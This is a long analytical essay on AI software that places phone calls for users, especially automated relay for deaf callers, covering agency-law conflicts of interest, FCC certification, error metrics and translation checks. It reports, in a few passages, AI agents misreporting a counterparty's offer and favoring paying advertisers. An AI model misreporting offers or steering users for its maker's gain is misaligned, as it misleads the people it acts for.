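When a user delegates a call to software, the maker's financial interests can affect the result. Suppose the patient asks for "an appointment soon", and the software's maker earns a fee from a chain of private clinics. The software says it has booked an appointment elsewhere because the usual clinic had nothing until March. All of this may be true, but the patient can't tell whether the software asked the usual clinic about cancellations first.

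In agency law, § 8.02 of the Restatement bars an agent from taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with work for the principal. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, cites a related principle in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), that an agent may not use gaps in its instructions to benefit itself or someone else without the principal's consent. Vague requests have many such gaps. Woodward's request for the two nearest dealerships left little room to favor an advertiser, but an AI told to "find me a good dealership" could easily pick an advertiser and still be following its instructions.

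Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can consent to a conflict of interest only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses every material fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover a specific act or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect. A line in the terms of service about "commercial partners" would hardly meet that standard, but a message before the booking might, such as "This clinic pays us $20 if you book. Your usual clinic has a waiting list. Do you want to join it?"

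Like commissions, pricing can give a company reasons to act against the user's interests. A company that charges by the call gains from making more calls, just as relay companies paid by the minute gained from longer ones, while a company that charges a flat monthly fee saves money by finishing quickly. Even without such an incentive, the software may settle too soon. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, AI buyers preferred the first offer they received so strongly that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If Gemini behaves the same way, the dealership that answers the phone fastest will probably get the work, even if it charges more.

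Desai and Riedl found that computer scientists' accounts of AI agents leave out the legal duties of loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include these duties in training. That training might stop a model from favoring an advertiser on its own initiative. It would help less against a company that deliberately builds the preference into its product, which is the situation relay's rules on incentives address.

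### Delegating the goal and relaying the commitments

Supporters of relay can accept that delegated calls are useful and still object to handing over the whole conversation. They can let the software choose its greeting and the order of its questions but require it to pass on facts, refusals and commitments exactly.

On the clinic call, the software would therefore give the patient's date of birth as the patient supplied it and never guess at a symptom. If the receptionist asks whether the pain has got worse, the software would send the patient that question in the receptionist's words and read out the answer. If the clinic turns down a request, the software would pass on the refusal as the receptionist phrased it, since "we have nothing this month" calls for a different response than "the doctor isn't taking new patients". Before accepting an offer, the software would show the patient all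 the details, such as Thursday at 9:40 with a different doctor and a $50 charge for late cancellation.

Pan and colleagues' results support the insistence on exact words. Their agents got better deals when they consulted the user, but they sometimes misreported the other side's offer. If a receptionist says "$52" and the software reports "$48", a patient who agrees has not really approved the price offered. Showing the patient the receptionist's exact words beside the software's account would make such errors easier to catch.

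Consulting the patient brings back the delays of typed relay, since a patient at work may not see the message for an hour. Some people delegate calls because they dread them and do not want to be consulted at all. They could set limits in advance, for example by accepting any doctor and any day except Tuesday, with no charge over $20. The software could then agree to any appointment within those limits but would have to ask the patient about anything outside them. A defender of agency law would call this actual authority, and the two views nearly agree on this point.

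They still differ more over remarks that are not clearly facts or commitments. "Told you twice already" is both a fact about the clinic's conduct and a complaint. A skilled representative might leave it out to get the patient an earlier appointment, but the patient might prefer a later appointment and an apology. Unlike an operator, who generally may not question the caller, the software can ask the patient before it dials whether to make the complaint and which appointment is on Tuesday.

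## Whether software can take the operator's place

An AI that bargains over appointments does things no relay operator may do, so its failures are weak evidence about the operator rules. Automated relay is a much closer test because the user still types every word, and software reads the words aloud and turns the reply into text. The companies that run the service must also meet standards the FCC wrote with human operators in mind.

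### Captions came first

Speech recognition entered relay through captioned calls. The FCC's *TRS Fund Support for internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) describes how operators produced these captions by "revoicing", which meant listening to the other party and repeating the words to speech recognition software. The software already wrote the captions, and the operator's job was to replace a stranger's accent and a noisy line with a clear voice it could process.

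In a 2018 declaratory ruling, the FCC decided that existing rules already allowed companies to leave the operator out. In *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024), TDIforAccess (TDI), the National Association of the Deaf and the Hearing Loss Association of America object that the FCC skipped the usual public comment and relied on a single flawed study by the research organization MITRE.

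Advocates in the Clear2Connect Coalition (2019) asked for more tests and for quality standards before anyone received payment for automatic captions. The FCC instead approved companies one at a time, usually with a conditional certification, which lets a company collect payment for a limited period while the FCC monitors its performance. The FCC (2020) certified MachineGenius first, in May 2020. In December, the FCC (2020) added InnoCaption, whose users could choose between software and an operator. The FCC (2024) certified four more automatic caption services in January 2024, including Nagish and Global Caption, which serves prisons.

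Certification took longer for relay than for captions, because relay software also has to speak for the user. Nagish applied in June 2022 to offer both services. It received conditional certification for captions about eighteen months later and for relay on December 23, 2024, almost a year after that. InnoCaption was also certified for automated relay in late 2024.

### What the companies had to show

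The rules on verbatim relay and clear speech are written for operators. The FCC extends them to software by requiring each applicant to explain how its service will meet every applicable minimum standard.

InnoCaption told the FCC that its software speaks the user's text "verbatim", in "a natural sounding human voice selected by the consumer". Nagish said it had chosen voices that people unused to speech synthesizers could understand, and that its software pauses longer for a period than for a comma. The FCC quotes both companies' descriptions of their own software in its January 2026 proposal. The rule they were addressing requires only a clear and articulate voice and does not specify how to measure that.

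A speech synthesizer can read text verbatim more easily than a person can, since it has no opinion about the clinic patient's complaint. Wrong or missing pauses are about the worst errors it can introduce. If the patient types "need move appt, not Tuesday, told you twice already" without the commas, the receptionist may hear "Tuesday told you twice already" as one phrase.

The reply is harder because recognition software has to work out which words the receptionist said. A wrong guess is not an intentional alteration, so a company could follow the statute and still deliver the wrong appointment time.

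With software, no stranger listens to the call, but the company still handles the words and can fail to keep them confidential. CaptionCall, a caption provider, agreed to a $34.6 million settlement in July 2024 after an FCC investigation into alleged privacy violations. Whether a company may keep transcripts matters more when there is no operator to overhear the call.

*Grant of Certification for Nagish, Inc* (FCC, 2026), issued on June 9, gives Nagish full approval for automated captions and automated relay for five years. The FCC had made the earlier certifications conditional because Nagish was a new applicant that relied entirely on software, and it wanted to see the service in operation first. It based the full approval on Nagish's application, amendments and annual reports, and the decision includes no accuracy or delay figures.

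The FCC also reserved the right to visit Nagish's offices unannounced. Nagish has no operators or call centers, so an inspector would learn more by placing scripted test calls, including some in a strong accent or from a noisy room.

Certified companies must tell the FCC about any substantive change to their service and certify that the service still meets the minimum standards. If Nagish or InnoCaption added a setting that polished users' text before reading it aloud, that would very likely count as a substantive change, and the company would have to explain how polishing is compatible with verbatim relay.

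### What goes when the operator goes

Speed is the most obvious gain. If the receptionist takes about half a minute to explain the clinic's cancellation policy in 75 words, an operator typing at the required minimum of 60 words a minute needs 75 seconds to relay it. Recognition software can show the text almost as fast as the receptionist speaks, though the patient still types as slowly as before.

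Privacy matters at least as much to some users. With software, a deaf patient can ask about a miscarriage or a debt without wondering what the operator thinks, or whether the same operator will answer tomorrow. A human operator hears the call, even though the confidentiality rule forbids gossiping about it. In a Nagish press release, chief executive Tomer Aharoni says the company grew out of the realization that deaf and hard-of-hearing people "rely on other humans" to communicate.

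Software also doesn't get tired at the end of a shift or take a dislike to a caller. An operator who finds clipped, ASL-influenced typing irritating may let the irritation show when reading it aloud, while a synthesizer uses the same voice for every caller.

Users may also feel more in charge. In The Daily Moth's *Nagish gets FCC certification as IP Relay provider*, a reporter for the deaf news service called a local park to ask when it would open. The app captioned the recorded menu, and the reporter pressed the numbers directly instead of asking an operator to do it. "I felt like I was in control," the reporter said. This was only one call, but phone menus are a known nuisance in operator relay.

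When software replaces an operator, the patient loses the small things the operator does besides converting speech and text. When the clinic's receptionist picks up and says "Hello? Who is this?", an operator can explain relay while the patient is still typing. A program that only reads out typed text leaves a silence, and the receptionist may hang up. An operator can also tell the patient that the receptionist sounds confused or that a second person has come on the line, while basic recognition software only transcribes the words.

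The rules restrict what operators may do unasked, which narrows the gap between an operator and software. The tasks they allow are mostly routine, and a company can automate many of them. For example, an app could play a short explanation of relay when someone answers, offer to redial after a dropped call, or label a long silence on the screen.

A language model could go further and detect that the receptionist was confused. But once it decides when to step in and what to say, it becomes a participant in the call, using words the patient did not write. Fixed phrases avoid that problem because the patient can read them beforehand and switch them off. However, they will sometimes be wrong for the moment, which an operator would have noticed.

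The FCC has asked whether automated relay providers can make sure that users reach 911 and 988, the suicide and crisis line. An operator-run service sends calls through a call center, while automated relay connects the user's app directly to the person called, much as other internet telephone services do. A misheard address or an unexplained silence could do far more damage on an emergency call than on a call to the clinic.

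### When recognition fails

The FCC's National Testing Lab measures the accuracy and delay of captions. According to the January 2026 proposal, tests there generally show automatic captions matching or beating the combined results for caption providers. The FCC published no figures with that statement and did not separate the results by accent or background noise.

The available accuracy figures come from companies and are reported in TDI's filing. ClearCaptions found 95% accuracy on 89% of the automatic calls it evaluated in June 2021, so about one call in nine presumably fell short. Nagish reported average accuracy of 95% in laboratory tests. Speech recognition has improved since 2021, and laboratory calls are probably easier than real ones, so neither figure is a good guide to accuracy on current calls.

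If a receptionist speaks at 150 words a minute, speech recognition software that is 95% accurate gets seven or eight words wrong every minute. Most of these errors may be harmless, but a count of wrong words doesn't show which ones matter. If the receptionist offers "nine-forty" and the screen shows "nine-fourteen", the patient arrives 26 minutes early. The reverse error makes the patient miss the appointment.

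TDI and its allies mainly object to the use of averages. Ten calls can average 95% with nine at 97% and one at 77%. The bad calls might be spread across users as an occasional nuisance, or they might always be one user's weekly call to a grandmother with a strong accent, so that the service never works well for the person that user most wants to talk to.

There are reasons to expect the second pattern. The organizations cite research showing that recognition software performs worse on speech that departs from standard American English, because developers train it mostly on standard speech. The studies cover several kinds of speech, including African American English and the speech of people with some medical conditions. Background noise makes the errors worse, and they add that people on the margins of society are more likely to live and work in noisy places. Their reply gives no error rates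 for any of these groups, so it doesn't show how much trouble they are likely to have.

ClearCaptions opposed parts of the petition but agreed that calls with dialects, accents, noise or non-standard speech can be a problem for software, and wrote that such calls "should be transferred to CAs". The FCC accepted in July 2024 that operators may improve the accuracy of a substantial portion of captioned calls.

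This evidence concerns captions. It also applies to relay, except that relay software recognizes only the other party's speech. A user with a speech disability who types is therefore not at risk of being misheard, and may be better off with a synthetic voice than with their own. The errors arise when that user calls people whose speech is hard to recognize, such as an uncle who slurs his words after a stroke or a mechanic standing next to a compressor. They never chose the software and won't see its mistakes.

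The operator's old job in captioning was also most useful here, because repeating the uncle's words clearly was the hardest part of the work for software. A fully automatic service saves money by removing the operator from every call, including calls that need one.

### Standards for relay software

The FCC proposed numerical standards for captions in 2020 and was still developing them in January 2026. It has therefore certified a series of automatic services without requiring a fixed accuracy score. A coalition of accessibility advocates and researchers raised concerns about how automated relay would perform on real calls and urged the FCC to adopt objective measures. In its January proposal, the FCC takes up that request, mostly by asking questions.

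Relay may need stricter accuracy standards than captions. The FCC believes that most caption users combine the text with whatever they can hear, while most relay users depend on the text alone. Someone with partial hearing may catch that "nine-fourteen" was really "nine-forty", but a deaf relay user has only the screen. InnoCaption and Nagish use the same recognition software for both services, so an error rate tolerable in captions could be harmful in relay.

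That is a good argument for a stricter standard, as long as operators have to meet it too. Operators also mishear accents and lose words on bad lines. If the FCC tested only the software, it could reject a service that makes fewer mistakes than the operators it would replace.

Delay is less straightforward. A caption user answers aloud, so captions that arrive three seconds late can make the user talk over the other party. A relay user types the reply, and at 40 words a minute the patient's nine-word message takes nearly fourteen seconds. Captions that arrive three seconds late would extend the receptionist's wait to about seventeen seconds of silence, and some receptionists hang up when they hear nothing. A useful test would measure the whole gap between the end of the receptionist's question and the start of the spoken answer, and record how much of it the software causes.

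For synthetic voices, the FCC asks how to measure accuracy, clarity and naturalness. It suggests having panels of listeners report what they heard, or borrowing audio quality standards from industry. Listening panels come closer to measuring what users need, since a voice can have excellent sound quality and still mispronounce the name of a drug. A deaf patient can't hear the error, and the receptionist may assume the patient typed the wrong name.

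The FCC also asks whether it should choose an independent tester or accept companies' own results, whether to publish scores, and whether to cut payments to services that do badly. It asks how to test calls by people who use screen readers or refreshable braille displays, which present text as raised dots. Text that arrives at the speed of speech may be too fast for a deafblind user who reads braille slowly, so a test that rewards only speed would favor the wrong service for that user.

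### What the fund pays for

The national relay fund's per-minute rates give companies reasons of their own to prefer one service over another.

| Service | Rate a minute to June 2026 | Rate a minute from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IP Relay, with an operator or automated | $2.1970 | $2.2710 |
| Internet captions with an operator | $1.40 | $1.45 |
| Automatic internet captions | $1.05 | $0.95 |

The FCC set the newer rates in an order it issued on June 30, 2026. Providers can earn another $0.23 a minute for captions made with an operator if the operator's pay is high enough.

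A provider now earns $22.71 for a ten-minute call handled as automated relay and $9.50 for one handled as automatic captions. The technology is largely the same, except that relay also reads the user's text aloud. Nagish lets users switch between the two during a call. This is convenient for someone with hearing and speech disabilities who can say a few words but gets tired, but switching also makes the bill harder to check. When the FCC certified the two companies, it warned them not to charge the relay rate for minutes in which the software only transcribed speech.

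Even a company that bills honestly has an incentive to steer people toward relay, and the FCC points out that it could do so through the design of its app. A large keyboard and a small microphone button might be enough. A user who could have spoken would then type instead, which slows the call and more than doubles the company's income from it. In *FCC Certification*, a press release about its relay approval, Nagish said it expected the approval to double its revenue projections for 2025. This shows how much relay minutes are worth to an automated provider, though not that Nagish steers anyone.

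The FCC has asked whether to pay only the caption rate unless records prove that the user relied on synthetic speech. Bills could be checked against a log of when the voice was running, without storing what was said.

Another problem is that the relay rate is the same with or without an operator. The FCC set the formula in 2022, before it had certified any automated relay service. It has since adopted separate rates for captions, partly to keep operators available. But a relay company with no call center and no interpreters or typists to pay still receives as much as one that employs people. InnoCaption suggested that the FCC consider separate rates for relay too. The FCC did not take up the suggestion in its June order and extended the existing formula for another year.

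### Keeping an operator in reserve

T-Mobile is the only company that still offers IP Relay with operators. The FCC has asked whether it should act to keep this form of relay from disappearing, and whether it should require every IP Relay service to include a human option. It has also asked whether being able to choose between companies protects users well enough.

The idea comes from a petition about captions that TDI and its allies filed in May 2024. They wanted users to be able to choose an operator at the start of a call and switch to one whenever the software failed. They also asked the FCC to stop certifying software-only caption services until it had written such a rule.

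Being able to choose between companies does not help someone in the middle of a call. A patient whose captions turn to nonsense while the receptionist explains a test result cannot change providers without hanging up. Prisoners may have no choice, because the FCC allows prisons to register for captions and IP Relay on their behalf, and they get whichever company the prison has signed up with.

Some companies replied that a choice between software and an operator might confuse older users, or that users would not know when an operator would do better. TDI and its allies called it offensive to suggest that users could not decide to ask for help, and argued that users are the first to see when captions stop making sense. They are clearly right about garbled captions. Plausible errors are harder to notice, because "nine-fourteen" looks as trustworthy as "nine-forty". This weakens the argument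 somewhat in relay, where users usually have no sound to compare with the text. Marking the words that the software was unsure of would help users decide when to ask for an operator.

Cost is a more serious objection. Nagish argued that every company would have to build a call center and train operators, most of whom might have little to do. The petitioners answered that companies could buy operator help from one another, and CaptionCall said it was willing to look into selling operator captions wholesale. CaptionCall, Hamilton Relay and the makers of CapTel phones all supported easy switching. They already have operators, so the rule would cost them less than it would cost their automated competitors. Their interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but the FCC would need to know what a shared pool of operators costs before it could judge the burden.

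The petitioners also expect switching to improve the software. Every request for an operator would mark a call on which recognition had probably failed, and companies could study what led to the failure, though they could not keep the conversation.

Who decides to switch to an operator also matters. ClearCaptions uses software that moves a call to an operator when it predicts that automatic captions will do badly, so the user doesn't have to notice the problem. That would not suit a patient who chose automated relay so that no stranger would hear about a diagnosis. The app should offer that patient an operator and wait for a yes. It should do the same when the receptionist asks for a human because the synthetic voice is hard to follow, since the patient would lose privacy if an operator joined.

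An operator who joins halfway through also doesn't know what has happened so far. "Not that one, the other Thursday" would make no sense to someone who missed the first offer. The patient could type a line of explanation or let the operator see the captions already on the screen, but some patients would rather start the call again.

Public comment on the proposal closed on May 18, 2026, according to the FCC's *CGB Announces Comment Dates for Internet-Based TRS Modernization NPRM* (2026). Nagish received its five-year certification three weeks later, before the FCC had decided whether to require a human option. Nagish has never employed operators, but its certification requires it to follow all applicable FCC rules, so it will have to find some if the FCC requires them.

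## Whether the user's meaning survives, and whether the user can check

Strict relay is easy to check, because the spoken words should match the typed ones. Once software translates the message into Spanish or tidies the English, a mismatch no longer shows that anything went wrong, so someone has to judge whether the meaning survived. The patient faces the same problem during the call, usually without being able to hear or understand what the software said to the receptionist.

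### Counting wrong words

Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They line up the software's version with the original and count the words that the software replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I). Dividing the total by the number of words in the original (N) gives the rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the patient sends the clinic a 60-word message that includes "I do not agree to sedation", and the software drops "not". That is a word error rate of 1.7%, which would please most developers, but the clinic hears that the patient agrees to sedation.

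Suppose the patient types "I do not want the Tuesday appointment" and the software says "Tuesday does not work for me". Only "not" lines up. The other changes are five substitutions and one deletion, so the word error rate is 6/7, or 86%. The new sentence is a little softer, but the receptionist would do the same thing after hearing either one.

The rate can pass 100% because insertions count. The polished version of the patient's usual message, with its "Hello" and its "I may have mentioned this before", is 16 edits away from the nine-word original, a rate of 178%. "I need to move my appointment. Not Tuesday. I've told you twice already" adds only four words and scores 44%. The more faithful version scores better here, but only because it happens to reuse the patient's words.

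Real recognition software produces the same odd results. *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a TED talk where the speaker said "you have not changed the story". One program left out "not" and had an error rate of 8.3% on the sentence. Another kept "not" but added "Uh, well" at the start, and had an error rate of 16.7%.

Readers' preferences also differ fairly often from a ranking by word errors. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 119 people read an original text beside two machine transcripts and chose the better one. They had no audio, much like a deaf relay user. Where everyone who judged a pair agreed, the transcript they chose had the lower word error rate 75.5% of the time. Counting wrong letters instead of wrong words raised the agreement to 86.3%. The best measure based on meaning did slightly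 better still, but the difference could have been chance. The recordings were clear readings from audiobooks, so the results are weak evidence about calls to a busy clinic desk. Counting letters also treats a missing "not" as a three-letter error, even though it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Measures that weigh meaning

A common alternative is a similarity score. Software converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences about similar things, and then measures how close the two lists are. This handles paraphrase much better than counting words does, but it is poor at detecting small wording changes that alter a claim. *MindCopilot* (2026), a paper on writing with AI, gives the example of deleting "some studies suggest", which makes a cautious claim sound certain but hardly affects the score.

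Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested such measures against doctors' judgment. Two clinicians compared 298 things patients had said with what recognition software had written, and judged whether someone reading only the transcript would have misunderstood the patient's condition. A relay user reading captions is in the same position. Similarity scores tracked the clinicians' answers better than word error rate did, but none of the existing measures tracked them well. The clinicians agreed on only 79% of cases before discussing them, and most of their disagreements were over whether an error was harmless or had a minor effect.

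Researchers now often ask a language model to judge instead. Ellis and colleagues tuned the instructions for one such judge, which then matched the clinicians' final labels on 45 of 50 new cases. *Interactive ASR* (2026) reports a judge that, on 120 pairs of sentences, agreed with ordinary readers about as closely as experts did. But when Gu and colleagues tried that method on their own material, people considered about 70% of the errors it flagged to be harmless.

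Gu and colleagues' own method lines up the two texts and cuts them into short segments. For each segment that differs, a language model answers set questions about what changed and whether a reader could still recover the meaning from the surrounding sentences. Fixed rules turn the answers into a label, and the final error rate counts only the wrong words in segments that changed the meaning. In the TED example, the rate is still 8.3% for the program that dropped "not", but falls to zero for the one that added "Uh, well". The method found 83% of the errors that people considered consequential.

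Counting only the errors that change the meaning can change which software looks best. Of two commercial services in the test, the one with fewer wrong words overall (9.6% against 11.1%) had slightly more that changed the meaning (3.6% against 3.4%). Two versions of Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, did worst. Researchers had reported in 2024 that Whisper sometimes invented whole phrases, often during silences. Gu and colleagues' figures combine invented words with missed and misheard ones, so they don't show how often Whisper still invents words.

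All these measures need a correct original to compare with. Nobody has one for the receptionist's speech during the call, but the patient's typed message is an original, so a checker could compare it with the new wording before the voice speaks. It therefore matters how easily a checker can be fooled.

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, changed one qualifier in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly". Four small, fast models, of the sort an app might use during a call, then classified each changed passage as the same in meaning as the original or different. Kaliutau then had the rest of each passage reworded, leaving the altered sentence as it was, and repeated the test. The table shows how often each model wrongly classified the meaning as the same.

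| Checking model | Only the qualifier changed | Rest of the passage reworded too | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

In one case DeepSeek approved a reworded passage while describing the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". The checklist instructed the models to reject any change in negation, frequency, certainty or similar points. It worked well, though it may make a checker too strict. With it, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only the heading had changed, and Kaliutau did not test the checklist on good paraphrases.

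This is a problem for a polishing app that relies on a second model to approve its rewording, because the checkers did worst when a message was reworded throughout, as polished messages are. A company would at least need to give its checker a list of what must not change, including the patient's "twice".

### How often human interpreters make mistakes

Human interpreters also change meanings, so a fair test of an AI system would compare it with them. The best-known figures come from a 2012 study by Flores and colleagues, who recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Families had a professional interpreter, an untrained one, or none. The researchers counted 1,884 errors, about 33 a visit.

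*Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of hospital studies, reports that omissions were the most common error in every group, making up 42% of professional interpreters' errors and 46% of untrained interpreters'. The gap was larger for "false fluency", or using a wrong or nonexistent word, which made up 14% of professionals' errors and 32% of untrained interpreters'. About 12% of professionals' errors could have affected the child's care, compared with 22% for untrained interpreters and 20% when there was no interpreter. Among professionals with at least 100 hours of training, the figure was 2%.

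*The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, a systematic review, describes examples of such errors from an earlier study by Flores and colleagues (2003). One interpreter told a mother to put amoxicillin, an antibiotic normally taken by mouth, into her child's ears. Others left out questions about drug allergies. One told a mother not to answer personal questions, which was more a decision to take over the conversation than a mistranslation.

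These interpreters worked in person and between spoken languages, so the figures don't apply directly to video relay. But they show that errors are normal even among professionals, and that most are harmless.

### How AI interpreters compare

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages that doctors had said to patients, including "um" and "ah". A researcher read each passage into Google Translate, and trained local interpreters translated recordings of the same passages. Professional translators who had not seen the originals then translated every result back into English. A clinician who did not know which versions came from the software decided which errors mattered medically.

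| Language | Google Translate: passages with a medically significant error (of 14) | Interpreter: same measure |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

Overall, the software made errors that mattered in 33.3% of passages, and the interpreters made them in 4.8%. Some errors reversed the meaning. An instruction that applied "even if you don't have a headache" became one that applied "if you don't have a headache". An explanation that the body attacks itself in autoimmune disease became a remark about "self-prevention".

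The passages averaged 78 words, and a single bad phrase was enough to fail one, so the alarming failure rate of a third may not apply to telephone calls, where people mostly speak in shorter turns. The study also used only 14 passages, the same ones for every language, and the weak Amharic result for interpreters may reflect one person's work. These percentages can't be compared with those from 2012 because Flores and colleagues reported the share of errors that mattered, while Feinberg and colleagues reported the share of passages that contained at least one such error.

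A medical system did much better on easier material. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared an app built at their own university with certified interpreters. The test used 33 scripted lines from ear, nose and throat appointments, translated between English and Spanish. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings from 1 to 5 without being told which came from the app. For keeping the meaning, the interpreters averaged 4.82 and the app 4.70, close enough to meet the researchers' standard for the app being no worse. For fluency, the interpreters averaged 4.86 and the app 3.72. The clinicians complained that the app misplaced pauses and delivered reassurance in a rigid rhythm.

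The two studies disagree about Spanish less than they seem to. Scripted lines contain no false starts, and LingualAI can draw on medical vocabulary and earlier dialogue. The studies also use different measures, and an average of 4.70 can include an occasional serious error, just as a good average for captions can include one terrible call.

The accuracy of a translation depends about as much on the language as on the software. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, describes a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues of written discharge instructions. Over 90% of the sentences that GPT-4 and Google Translate produced in Spanish and Chinese had no error that could mislead a patient. In Russian, the figure was about 89% for GPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate. Several newer models have since replaced GPT-4, but Feinberg and colleagues found similar differences between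 languages this year. Earlier work described in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* also found ChatGPT better than Google Translate in Spanish but worse in Vietnamese. A company that tests its app only in Spanish will probably overestimate how well it works in Burmese.

### Rewording and summaries in the same language

A patient's meaning may change even when the software stays in English and is asked only to correct the grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three language models drafts of 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's feedback. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models moved the essays further from their original meaning than the students' own revisions had.

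One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. A model's grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed "perhaps" from the conclusion. The reason now counts against the conclusion. The expert feedback sometimes asked for better arguments, which may have led the models to do more than fix grammar, but that does not explain why one of them reversed the meaning of a clause.

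In the same paper, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a language model. Those who relied on it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to end up neutral. They chose how much to use it, so people without strong views may have used it more. But a drift toward neutrality would hurt someone calling to complain, and it would happen without anyone intending it, unlike the deliberate softening of offensive speech.

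Summaries often drop the limits on a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Three of the models made the findings broader than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, even when instructed to be accurate. These models are now old, but the newer ones in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, so it isn't safe to assume that the problem has gone away.

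Relay users can ask for a summary, and might want one of the clinic's recording about blood tests. If the recording says that most patients can take their usual tablets beforehand, but the summary says "take your usual tablets", a patient who should skip theirs may take them. The patient can't tell from the summary that "most" was left out.

Errors also pass from one intermediary to the next. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products that write the doctor's notes from the audio of a consultation. The simulated consultations contained 20 interpreter errors. One product carried 11 into the notes and the other carried 12. Of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient, the first product carried over 8 and the second all 10, compared with 3 and 2 of the 10 errors in interpreting the clinician. This is probably because the scribes had the clinician's own English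 but only the interpreter's version of what the patient said. Omissions usually survived too, since an English transcript contains no trace of a remark the interpreter left out.

The patient would know the remark was missing because they had made it. This is the main argument for read-back, which means showing users what the intermediary said in their name, in a form they can follow.

### Captions for signing users

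Hearing callers check their own speech by hearing it. In a January 2026 proposal, the FCC starts from that comparison and asks whether video relay companies should have to caption what the interpreter says aloud, so that signing users can compare the captions with what they signed. The FCC connects the idea to the ban on intentional alteration and the requirement for qualified interpreters, and notes that consumer organizations had already raised concerns about the quality of video relay interpreting.

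Captions would show the patient much of what interpreting research describes. If an interpreter voiced "told you twice already" as "I may have mentioned this", the patient could see the mistake and correct it. The patient would also see anything the interpreter said to the receptionist on their own, such as an answer to a question they hadn't passed on to the patient.

The FCC asks whether the differences in grammar between ASL and written English might "cause confusion or impede the flow of conversation" when both are shown at once. The two languages often put events in a different order, as in Metzger's pediatric examination, so a signer who expected the captions to follow the order of the signs might stop the interpreter over a good translation. After two or three such interruptions, many people would stop checking the captions.

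Someone fluent in both languages probably won't be confused for long. But captions are least useful to people who use video relay because they find written English difficult, and these users also have the most to lose from a bad translation. The FCC asks whether users should be able to switch captions on and adjust them. That would help people who find captions distracting, but it would not give anyone another way to check the translation.

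The captions also lag behind the interpreter, who works a few words behind the signer, so the receptionist has already heard a wrong sentence by the time the patient reads it. By then the patient is signing the next sentence and has to look away from the interpreter to read. A captioning error could also make a correct interpretation look wrong, though this should be fairly rare because a professional speaking clearly into a headset is easy for software to transcribe. The captions cannot show whether the interpreter sounded annoyed or apologetic.

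The FCC has raised a related question about captioning the hearing party's speech as well. Those captions may be the more useful ones for names and numbers. If the interpreter signs 9:40 and the caption reads "nine-fourteen", the patient knows to ask which is right.

### Back-translation

English captions don't help an English speaker check a Spanish translation of their words. One possible check is back-translation, in which software translates the Spanish back into English and shows the result. Feinberg and colleagues relied on this method to find errors, and it clearly exposed the reversed headache instruction. But they used professional translators, who worked afterward with as much time as they needed. Nobody in the study used back-translation to catch an error during a conversation.

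Translating the Spanish back into English would hide some problems in the clinic call. The formal "se lo dije" and the familiar "te lo dije" both come back as "I told you", so the patient cannot see that one of them might insult the receptionist. The masculine "otro doctor" and the feminine "otra doctora" both come back as "another doctor". If the software translated "appointment" as "nombramiento", which means an appointment to a post, the return translation would still say "appointment", and the patient would approve a sentence that made no sense in Spanish. Using a different company's model for the return translation would catch some errors like this last one, but it would not reveal differences that English does not express.

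Back-translation is also likely to raise false alarms. A good translation often comes back in slightly odd English, and the patient cannot tell whether the translation or the back-translation made it odd. If software compares the texts instead, it faces the same conditions that misled Kaliutau's checkers, because a back-translation is reworded throughout.

A short note beside the back-translation, such as "polite form", can add some of what the back-translation leaves out. The patient would have to trust the software's description of its own work, but the note is easier to get right than the translation.

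### Confirmation before speaking

If the software waits for approval before it speaks, the patient can prevent an error instead of correcting it afterward. This works best when the software rewords English, because the patient can read both versions. When it translates, the patient has to check a back-translation, so the check is only as reliable as that back-translation.

Approval adds delay. LingualAI already took an average of 9.7 seconds to recognize, translate and speak each message. Singh and colleagues consider that short enough to be a normal pause in conversation, which may be true in an examination room where both people can see the app working, but ten seconds of silence is long on the telephone. If the patient took another five seconds to read and approve each message, the gap would grow to nearly fifteen. Singh and colleagues did not test an approval step, and neither they nor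 Feinberg and colleagues measured how many errors users would catch with one. People also tend to stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval.

A sensible compromise is to ask for approval only when a mistake would matter. The software could pause for refusals, agreements, dates, amounts of money and names of drugs, and speak everything else immediately. If one message in five needed a five-second check, the average delay would be one second per message. A simple program with no language model could also confirm that every number and weekday in the original appears in the new version. It would catch a missing "twice" but pass "my Tuesday appointment", because Tuesday is in both versions.

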